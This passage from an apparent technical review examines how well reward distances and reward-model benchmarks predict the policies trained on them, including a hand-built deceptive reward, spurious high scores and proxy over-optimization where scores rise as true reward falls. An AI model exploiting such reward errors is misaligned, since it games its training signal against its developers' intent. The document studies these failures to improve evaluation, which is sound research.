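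Of the six reward functions, one was the true reward and four were learned. Regression fitted the true reward's values directly, and preference learning used comparisons between stretches of behavior. The other two learned rewards came from versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. The researchers wrote the sixth, Mirage, by hand to defeat their own method.

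They trained policies on each reward function in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall in a different place, using nine random seeds in each. They measured EPIC distances only in the original maze, using three coverage distributions: the behavior of a random policy, the behavior of an expert, and a mixture that switches randomly between the two. In the table, returns closer to zero are better.

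| Reward function | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
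| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | Below 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The table can serve as a small surrogate validation, with each reward function as one treatment. The $R^2$ values below relate distance to return in the original maze. They were calculated for this report from Gleave and colleagues' averages, because the paper gives no $R^2$ for the table.

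| Coverage | $R^2$ without Mirage | $R^2$ with Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Expert | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Distance looks like an excellent surrogate when Mirage is excluded. Under random coverage, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the strength of the correlation then starts at 0.88, which would meet the German cut-off of 0.85. When Mirage is included, the interval contains zero under random coverage and runs from 0.22 to 0.99 under mixed coverage.

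Six points are weak evidence either way, and these fall into two groups. Three reward functions gave returns between −5.2 and −5.6, and three gave returns of −27 or worse, so $R^2$ mostly measures whether distance separates the good rewards from the bad ones. Almost any sensible score can separate them when Mirage is left out. Gleave and colleagues reject correlating the returns of whole episodes because shaping distorts it, but that method also gets an $R^2$ of 0.98 under random coverage.

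Distance did not help rank the three good rewards. In the original maze, the policies trained on them earned returns too close to tell apart. In the changed maze, the preference reward was the furthest of the three from the true reward, yet it produced the best policies, better even than those trained on the true reward.

The paper also plots distance and regret for snapshots of the learned rewards taken during their training, and the two curves track each other closely. The snapshots add data points, but both quantities tend to fall as a reward model improves, so they would probably track each other to some extent anyway.

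### One bad state

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where its reward is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely gets that far, and an expert doesn't pass the state on its way to the goal. Under random coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.017 (a correlation of 0.9994), about half that of the best learned reward, so a developer choosing the closest candidate would have picked Mirage over all four learned rewards. Under expert coverage, its distance is zero, up to estimation error.

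Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as any in the experiment. Training moves a policy toward high scores, and the highest scores in this maze are at the faulty state. EPIC's regret bound is too loose to be useful here because coverage of that state is so low that $K$ is enormous.

The one warning sign was the wide confidence interval for Mirage's distance under random coverage. It ran from 0.0035 to 0.035, while the intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of their averages. The estimate for Mirage probably depended on how often the random policy reached the faulty state. An interval that wide should make a developer suspect a rare state with a very different reward. Under expert coverage, the interval for Mirage looks much like the one for the true reward, so a developer would get no such warning.

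Coverage that mixes the expert and random policies reveals the problem, because the expert gets past the wall and the random policy then strays from the path. But this requires an expert, and Gleave and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward. A developer who can do that already knows much of what the distance was supposed to predict. The mixture also worked partly because the two policies together could reach the faulty state, which isn't guaranteed in a larger environment.

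Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 0.705, about the distance between two unrelated functions, although policies trained on it performed nearly as well as the expert. They report that the ranking of rewards changed under only one of the four deliberately poor coverage distributions they tried. Their table shows a change under two, but in the second only the two AIRL rewards, both useless for training, swapped places.

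### Rewards that can't train a new policy

Mirage is artificial, but the AIRL rewards failed without anyone designing them to. AIRL trains a policy and a reward function together. A classifier learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's, the reward function comes from the classifier, and the policy trains on that reward until its behavior resembles the expert's. In the original maze, the policies AIRL produced had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

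Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the original policy made, but not for the different ones a new policy makes. Here EPIC distance was a better guide than watching the original policies. Anyone who watched them would have approved both rewards, but the rewards' distances were 0.40 or more under every normal coverage distribution, which correctly indicated a problem.

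In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the same failure in rewards learned from preferences, which is closer to how developers train chatbots. They alternated between training a policy and collecting comparisons of its behavior, using the true reward in place of a human judge. They then froze the finished reward model and trained new policies on it.

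One experiment with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, up to eight million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. Reward learning was run ten times for each setting, and five new policies were trained on each resulting reward model. Longer training made the original policies better and the new ones worse, so a developer who judged the reward models by the original policies would have preferred the models that produced worse new policies.

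The likely reason is that a well-trained policy mostly produces good behavior. After eight million steps, most comparisons were between high-reward stretches of running, so the reward model had little data on how a robot gets from falling over to running, which is where a new policy has to start.

The other experiment used a grid split in half by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The original policies rarely went outside, so little data constrained the reward model there, and it sometimes scored outside states higher than any inside state. These spurious high scores are naturally occurring Mirages. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original.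 The spurious scores differed between models, so averaging reduced them.

McKinney and colleagues also measured EPIC distance in a smaller grid with a single goal. An agent there only has to reach one corner, so it can tolerate a lot of error in the reward elsewhere. Once the original policy had trained for more than 400,000 steps, the learned reward's distance from the true reward began to increase, but new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse.

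Reward models can pass this retraining test and still fail when policies train for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that corrects a faulty reward function using human preferences. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the policy trained for many more steps than the researchers used during the repair. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

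### Thousands of random rewards

In their STARC experiments, Skalse and colleagues used 49,152 pairs of random reward functions. For each pair, they calculated the regret of optimizing one reward instead of the other, then tested how well 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards correlated with that regret.

| Standardization | Normalization and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
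| EPIC | L2 norm for both | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 norm for both | 0.782 |
| STARC (Value-Adjusted Levelling) | L2 norm for both | 0.856 |
| STARC (Value-Adjusted Levelling) | L1 norm for both | 0.873 |
| EPIC | Largest single value for both, weighted in the normalization | 0.052 |

The STARC standardization beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalization and distance, so its advantage probably didn't come from picking the best of many variants. More surprisingly, the variant in the last row starts from the same canonical form as EPIC, but combining the differences in another way removes almost all of its predictive value. Its distance depends on the single largest gap between two rewards, and that gap may be on a transition that never happens. A developer can't assume that a new variant of a distance will predict as well as the original.

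Random rewards may not resemble the rewards that developers choose between. The errors of learned reward models tend to be concentrated in places their training data didn't cover, as in the grid with two halves. Random pairs also probably range from nearly identical to nearly opposite, whereas a developer's candidates have all learned from similar data and are probably at similar distances from the true reward. As with the cholesterol drugs, a narrower range lowers the correlation even if the slope and scatter stay the same. The correlation for the L2 version of STARC would fall from 0.86 to 0.64 if the range of distances were halved, and to 0.31 if it were cut to a fifth. The actual drop may be smaller, since STARC's bound on regret also limits the scatter when distances are small.

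The experiment also covers only optimal policies, which solvers can find exactly in such tiny environments. It leaves out partial training, neural networks and policies that get stuck, and the researchers could calculate every distance without sampling. In their robot arm task, a reward function that mostly favored the right target was an estimated 1.26 from the true reward, not much closer than a random reward function at 1.38. They trained no policies on these rewards, so they did not test whether the correlation of 0.86 holds in this larger environment.

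Even a correlation that holds up may not protect a developer from a bad choice. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, asks how much someone can lose by always choosing the candidate that an evaluator scores highest on each task, if all they know is the evaluator's correlation with real outcomes. With $K$ candidates, a correlation of $r$ guarantees anything at all only if

$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}.$$

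Suppose we treat distance as the evaluator, reward models as the candidates and environments as the tasks. EPIC's correlation of 0.778 then guarantees nothing about the quality of the chosen reward model when there are eight or more candidates, and the best STARC correlation in the table guarantees nothing when there are 13 or more. Neither correlation would give any guarantee to the team with twenty candidate reward models. Even with only five candidates, the correlation would have to be above 0.999 to guarantee a choice within five percentage points of the best, whatever the outcomes.

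These are worst cases, and distances with such correlations would usually lead to much better choices. But the worst case is plausible here, since Mirage is an example of it. Viola also finds that some statistics based on the size of ranking mistakes give tighter guarantees than correlation for choosing a candidate on each task. Researchers who test reward distances could report one of these alongside correlation.

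### Learned rewards in two more simulations

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD and EPIC on learned rewards and trained a policy on each reward. They repeated the whole process, including reward learning, five times. The table gives average results for Reacher, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The distances in the table were measured over a random policy's behavior. Higher returns are better.

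| Reward function | DARD distance | EPIC distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward, shaped | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on impossible transitions too | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the preference reward above the ordinary regression reward, even though the policy trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much return. DARD ranks the two correctly, including under expert coverage. Calculated as for PointMaze, the $R^2$ between distance and return is 0.46 for DARD and almost zero for EPIC.

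However, DARD's advantage depends on a single bad reward function. Its distance is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. The loss was negligible at a distance of 0.050 but 60% of the return at 0.064. Nobody could have chosen a safe cut-off between those two values without training the policies first.

In the bouncing balls task, the policy trained on the true reward had the lowest average return, 9.6. The policy trained on a shaped version of that reward had a return of 12.0, presumably because shaping made it easier to learn from. The regression and preference rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.69 and 0.70, no closer to the true reward than an unrelated function would be, but policies trained on them had returns of 12.0 and 10.8. Their DARD distances were 0.03 and 0.11, which matches the order of their returns. Neither distance measures how easy a reward function is to optimize,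 so neither could have predicted that both policies would do better than the one trained on the true reward.

DARD also does badly in PointMaze, where neighboring transitions earn nearly the same reward. EPIC worked tolerably there but failed on learned rewards in Reacher, where DARD worked tolerably. To choose between the two metrics for a new task, a developer would have to know in advance which of these tasks it resembles.

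Nyanhongo and colleagues designed a more recent distance for cases with few sampled transitions. They used it to identify which of several agents a reward function came from, in seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four types of reward function in each. It was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. This is useful for interpreting behavior, but the experiment inferred rewards from existing behavior, while a developer needs to predict the behavior that a reward function will produce. Nobody trained a new policy on the inferred rewards to measure regret.

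### Choosing among rewards that already work

Yu and colleagues' 2025 survey describes reward distances as particularly suitable for evaluation without policy training when the true rewards are available. The most relevant recent result, from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), gives less reason for confidence. The paper compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on what the policy does. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the best reward from each round and the reference reward that comes with the task. They tested four systems on ten robot-arm tasks and four other control tasks, with ten runs of five rounds each.

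The rewards were clearly related to the reference. On the robot-arm tasks, three of the four systems had average distances of about 0.2 and the other about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But distance did not predict which rewards produced better policies. The rank correlation between distance and performance within a task was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, although it reached 0.4 in one direction or the other on individual tasks. Over five rounds of revising the rewards on the robot-arm tasks, their distance from the reference fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of system and task and rose significantly in ten.

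The test itself may explain some of this. For the robot-arm tasks, distance was measured to a detailed reward that gives credit for reaching, grasping and placing an object, while performance was the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded at least once. A reward function can be far from the detailed reward and still train a policy that succeeds often. The coverage also came entirely from competent policies, and distances computed with that kind of coverage failed to detect Mirage. A new policy spends much of its training on incompetent behavior, where these distances reveal little about the reward.

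The analysis also leaves out most of the failures. In one round on a button-pressing task, a system called Eureka wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. The analysis compared only the best reward from each round with the reference. A distance might well separate the reward that gave 0% from the one that gave 89%, as EPIC separated the AIRL rewards from the good ones in PointMaze, but testing that would have required measuring the distance from the reference to all eight.

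## How well do reward model benchmarks predict the language models trained on them?

Developers of language models mostly compare reward models by how accurately they rank better answers above worse ones on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. In 2024, groups led by Hamish Ivison, Yanjun Chen and Xueru Wen found that more accurate reward models do not reliably produce better language models. Chen's group called this the "accuracy paradox". That same year, Evan Frick and colleagues built the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and included RLHF training in their analysis. Since then, developers of new benchmarks have been expected to show that their scores predict results outside the benchmark.

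### One benchmark, two kinds of optimization

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 questions in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. In most areas, a reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and is correct if the good one gets the highest score. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

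RewardBench 2 first tested its benchmark against best-of-16 selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. With 113 reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.91, so this result narrowly misses the German standard for a valid surrogate.

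The test conditions were favorable, though. The reward models varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation. The developers also chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that choosing among their answers revealed little about the reward model.

The second test used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method. The researchers trained 17 policies from the same language model, each with a different reward model, and averaged each policy's results over nine benchmarks. The starting model averaged 54.1.

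| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the language model | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five with a different base model or different training questions | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

(The last two columns come from different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

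The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were also the best of the 17 at picking one answer out of 16. But PPO training on them improved the language model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with about 6 points for the nine matching reward models. The mismatch between Llama Instruct and Tulu seems small, since both descend from the same pretrained model. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the training with a weaker penalty for drift.

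The paper doesn't report a correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results, but its published scores imply one of 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Without the three that have reversed preferences, which no developer would consider using, the correlation is −0.72. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results is 0.65. A developer choosing among them by benchmark score would therefore tend to choose well for best-of-16 selection but badly for PPO. Among the nine matching reward models, benchmark score made no visible difference to PPO results, even though it ranged over almost 19 points.

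Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE, so another benchmark of the same kind wouldn't have predicted the trained language models any better.

The developers conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for successful RLHF but not sufficient. They advise against just downloading the reward model with the highest score, and recommend applying its training recipe to a base model that matches the policy. The "not sufficient" part is well supported, but "prerequisite" is more doubtful. One of the reward models with reversed preferences scored 41.4 on the benchmark, and the policy trained on it averaged 56.4, the same as the policy trained on a reward model that scored 69.5.

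### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. If a reward model ranks all answers to a question correctly, best-of-n always picks the best one available, however small the differences between scores are. Policy gradient training also depends on the size of those differences.

Suppose a language model gives a good answer to a question half of the time and a poor answer the other half. One reward model scores the answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have perfect ranking accuracy. In the simple policy gradient calculation used earlier, an answer's initial push is its probability times its advantage. The good answer gets a push of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 from the second, fifty times less.

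Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this property by the reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that a given language model actually produces:

$$\text{reward variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R(y) - \hat R(y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the language model writes independently to the same question. In the example, it is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second.

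Putting both reward models on the same overall scale doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the second one may use the rest of its range for answers that this language model almost never gives. Standard GRPO should be less affected, since it rescales the scores separately for each question.

Their main theorem gives a minimum time for policy gradient training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so it is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. The theorem covers increases in the true reward as well as in the reward model's own scores. When the variance is low, the training objective is almost flat, and the proof shows that its curvature is also too small for training to speed up soon. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

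A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. But if a reward model scores one good answer much higher than everything else, the policy will quickly move to that answer, even if the reward model ranks all other pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, its ranking accuracy could be as low as 0.2%. These results only show what is possible, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because an inaccurate reward model eventually pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

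The variance also depends on the language model. Imagine two reward models that each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A language model that sometimes writes the first answer but never the second can learn from the first reward model, while the second gives it nearly constant scores. The opposite may be true for another language model, in which case no single ranking of reward models can be right for both.

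To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on six reward models and on the gold reward, a reward model called ArmoRM. Five of the six were trained on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The researchers made the sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the five reward models trained on mixtures.

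| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

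The squeezed reward model produced much slower improvement than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the training questions, training on one of the learned reward models improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

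These figures make the case against accuracy look stronger than it is. The five learned reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the language model's own answers, so comparing them can't show which property mattered. Variance and accuracy diverge only in the squeezed model, which the researchers built for that purpose, as Gleave and colleagues built Mirage. The squeezed model proves that accuracy can fail as a predictor, but not that reward models with this flaw are common.

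A second experiment used four public reward models and several language models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, as predicted. The experiment also showed that high variance isn't enough without accuracy. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model, and its own scores rose the most in training, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them.

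### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy may be a poor guide because it counts all mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues instead classify a reward model's errors by how they affect policy gradient training.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may end up giving the bad answer |
| A common bad answer scores above the current average but below the best answer | Harmful, because training can stall there |
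| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the current average | Usually benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A common, mediocre answer gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

The last row follows from the trap described at the start, where training on the true reward gets stuck on mediocre answers. The demonstration has five possible answers: an excellent one with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and three with −1. In the hardest version, the policy starts by giving the excellent answer 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time, so the average reward is zero.

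| Answer | True reward | Starting probability | Push under the true reward | Push if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Bad (all three) | −1 | 45% | −0.45 | −0.045 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre answer got eight times the push of the excellent one, and in the simulation the policy concentrated on the mediocre answer and stagnated. With the wrong score of −1, only the excellent answer got a positive push, and the policy moved directly to it. The rarer the excellent answer was at the start, the longer the delay under the true reward.

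This delay can provably be arbitrarily long, but the guaranteed slowdown grows very slowly as the starting probability $p$ of the excellent answer falls. The time needed is at least of order $p^{-14/13}$ under the true reward and at most of order $p^{-1}$ with the helpful error, so the guaranteed ratio between the two grows only like $p^{-1/13}$. Ignoring constants, $p$ would have to be one in ten trillion to guarantee a tenfold slowdown. The actual slowdown may be much larger than this lower bound.

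It also assumes that raising the probability of one answer does not raise the probability of similar answers. If the mediocre answer resembles the excellent one, moving the model toward the mediocre answer need not hinder it from learning the excellent one. Such resemblance seems likely for many chat answers, where a mediocre explanation has a lot in common with a good one.

The fourth row of the table of errors is consistent with Mirage, in which an error in one rarely visited state ruined policies, because the row's proof covers only a limited amount of training. An error that is harmless in a short run may cause harm in a longer one. The longer the training, the rarer the affected answers must be for the proof to hold, and their permitted probability falls exponentially. In the theorem's units, with answer features of length 1, each additional unit of training time divides that probability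 by about 22,000.

The trap also appears in real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the answer with a verb. If the aim is to follow both, giving half the reward for following one is the harmful kind of error. When one instruction was much easier than the other, training with partial credit sometimes taught the model only the easier one. When training rewarded only full success, the model learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked well, so the starting probabilities aren't the only factor.

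### Harm-aware accuracy

The classification suggests a better score. Shang and colleagues define harm-aware accuracy, which forgives a ranking mistake if the rejected answer still scores below the average for the language model's own answers. For a pair with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the reward model gets credit if

$$\hat R(y^-) < \max\{\hat R(y^+),\, \bar V\},$$

where $\bar V$ is its average score for answers that the language model writes to the same question (ten, in their experiments). Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer −0.6 and the rejected answer −0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. If $\bar V$ is 0, harm-aware accuracy doesn't, since training will push both answers down anyway. If $\bar V$ is −0.5, the mistake counts, because training will now make the rejected answer more likely.

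They tested both scores by training each combination of four language models and 13 public reward models three times, for 156 runs. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that uses less computation than PPO, and ArmoRM again served as the gold reward. The next table gives rank correlations, derived from the paper's published results, between three scores and the improvement in true reward.

| Language model | Ranking accuracy, training questions | Harm-aware accuracy, training questions | Ranking accuracy, RewardBench 2 questions |
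|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | Just under 0.4 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts better than ordinary accuracy for both Llama models, but its correlation never reaches 0.4 and is negative for OLMo. For Qwen, the two scores are almost identical. Qwen3 1.7B Base has had no training as an assistant, so its own answers probably score so low that hardly any rejected answer falls below their average, and the new rule excuses almost no errors. Giving less weight to answers that the language model is unlikely to write didn't consistently help.

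Thirteen reward models are too few for precise estimates. A correlation of 0.34 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.75, so the score could be fairly useful or misleading.

OffsetBias, a reward model based on Llama 3, was the most accurate of the 13 on the training questions. A developer who chose it would have missed 26% of the best available improvement for the larger Llama model, 18% for the smaller one, 16% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy instead, the developer would have found the best reward model for both Llama models but missed 22% of the improvement for OLMo.

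Neither score predicted the worst outcome. The reward model InternLM2 1.8B ranked 82.8% of the training pairs correctly, a higher share than seven of the other twelve reward models. Yet it made the smaller Llama model so much worse that a GPT-4 judge preferred the new answers to the original ones in only 0.9% of cases. For the other reward models, this figure was about 70% or more. InternLM2 also made Qwen much worse and gave the larger Llama model the smallest improvement, but it was the best of all 13 reward models for OLMo.

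Its score on RewardBench 2 was only 39.0, so a developer who required a high benchmark score would have avoided this failure. The same rule would also have excluded RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest score (30.6) but gave the second-largest improvement for both OLMo and the larger Llama model. This is another reason to doubt that a reward model needs a high benchmark score to be useful for training.

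### A reported success with six reward models

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report much better results for their own benchmark, which tests whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two answers of similar general quality, but only one meets the user's personal criteria. The most accurate model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in about 75% of cases.

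To test whether their benchmark predicts behavior, Ma and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO with a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A larger language model judged the answers by the user's criteria. They conclude that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Their strongest evidence is the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. It was 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, where 1 is perfect.

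That is easy to reach with only six items. Under their formula, a random order gets about 0.70 on average, and any order that puts the right reward model first gets at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The benchmark identified the best reward model, which would happen one time in six by chance, but it put the second-best last. The ordinary rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, which are no better than the correlations Shang and colleagues consider weak.

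The reward model InternLM2 1.8B again came last on the benchmark, with about 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. But it came second of six in both kinds of optimization.

Ma and colleagues defend the result by pointing out that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs in each of three subject areas, so the accuracies are precise to about three percentage points. But this doesn't address the problem, because more test pairs make each reward model's accuracy more precise without adding any reward models to compare.

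The PPO results were also erratic. The researchers trained without a penalty for drift, and two of the six policies scored lower on average than the untrained language model. One policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on questions about society, where the untrained model scored 0.14. Repeating the training might well change rankings based on such results.

### Why the correlations differ

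The studies reach such different numbers partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Questions used to score the reward models | Judge of the result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Different from those the language model answered | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Different from the training questions | Nine benchmarks | 0.72, or −0.72 without the reversed three |
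| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | Training questions, with the language model's own answers | ArmoRM | 0.20 (rank) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Training questions | ArmoRM | −0.21 to 0.34 (rank) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | RewardBench 2 | ArmoRM | −0.89 to 0.18 (rank) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Same as those the language model answered | Language model with the user's criteria | 0.26 (rank) |
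| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Same source as the training questions | Language model with the user's criteria | 0.37 (rank) |

The method of optimization probably matters most. RewardBench 2 provides the cleanest evidence, because the correlation changed sign even though the reward models and their benchmark scores stayed the same. Best-of-16 selection also leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model only has to judge the kind of answers it would have seen anyway, whereas in PPO the answers change during training. Ma and colleagues' best-of-16 result doesn't really count against this explanation, because six reward models are too few to distinguish a weak correlation from a strong one.

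The correlation depends less on the number of reward models than on their range in quality. Adding three obviously bad candidates changed it from −0.72 to 0.72. Only the correlation among plausible candidates is relevant to a developer, and in every PPO or RLOO experiment in the table, that correlation is weak, negative or too imprecise to use.

Scoring reward models on the questions that the language model will train on seems to predict its improvement better. In the experiments by Shang and colleagues, the correlation between reward model accuracy and improvement was higher on those questions than on RewardBench 2 for all four language models. For OLMo, reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores consistently gave smaller improvements. But accuracy was still a weak predictor even on the training questions, where the highest correlation was 0.34.

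The gold reward may be the most underrated of these differences. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for the smaller Llama model with a gold model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family instead of ArmoRM, and describe the trends as similar. The published results imply that harm-aware accuracy again had the higher rank correlation, at 0.89, but that the correlation for ordinary accuracy was 0.76, up from −0.11 with ArmoRM.

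Most of this jump probably comes from similarity between reward models in the same family. Five of the 13 reward models in the repeat belong to the new gold model's family, and those five produced the five largest improvements. They also agreed with the gold model's rankings more than most of the others did. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was about 0.1 among those five and about 0.5 among the other eight. So a high correlation may show only that some candidates rank responses much as the gold model does, including where it is wrong.

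A different judge can also reverse the ranking of individual reward models. GPT-4 compared the larger Llama model's answers before and after training. It preferred the new answers most often (77% of the time) when the reward model was RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate by ArmoRM's standard, and least often (65%) when it was OffsetBias, the most accurate. Each figure comes from a single training run, and GPT-4 has its own biases. People didn't compare the trained models' answers in any of these experiments, so a developer who wants to please human users can't tell which judge to trust.

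## Does agreement survive stronger optimization?

Developers measure a reward model's ranking accuracy, or its distance from a gold model, on answers that exist before training. Training then favors answers that the reward model overrates, including some that were too rare to affect the measurement. As a result, a close relation between score and true reward can weaken or reverse.

### How a correlation wears out

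*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one question. The reward model's score is 60% true reward and 40% spurious feature. The table below assumes that only the bad answer has this feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
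| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The bad answer has the highest score, but it is so rare under the starting policy that score and true reward have a correlation of 0.82. Suppose training then penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. If training finds the best policy under that penalty, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta \hat R}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $\hat R$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the optimization strength, which rises as the penalty weakens.

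| β | Share of bad answers | Average score | Average true reward | Correlation over the current policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.75 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | −1.00 |

The score keeps rising, while the true reward improves at first and then falls well below where it started. The last column explains the turn. Differentiating the formula for the probabilities gives

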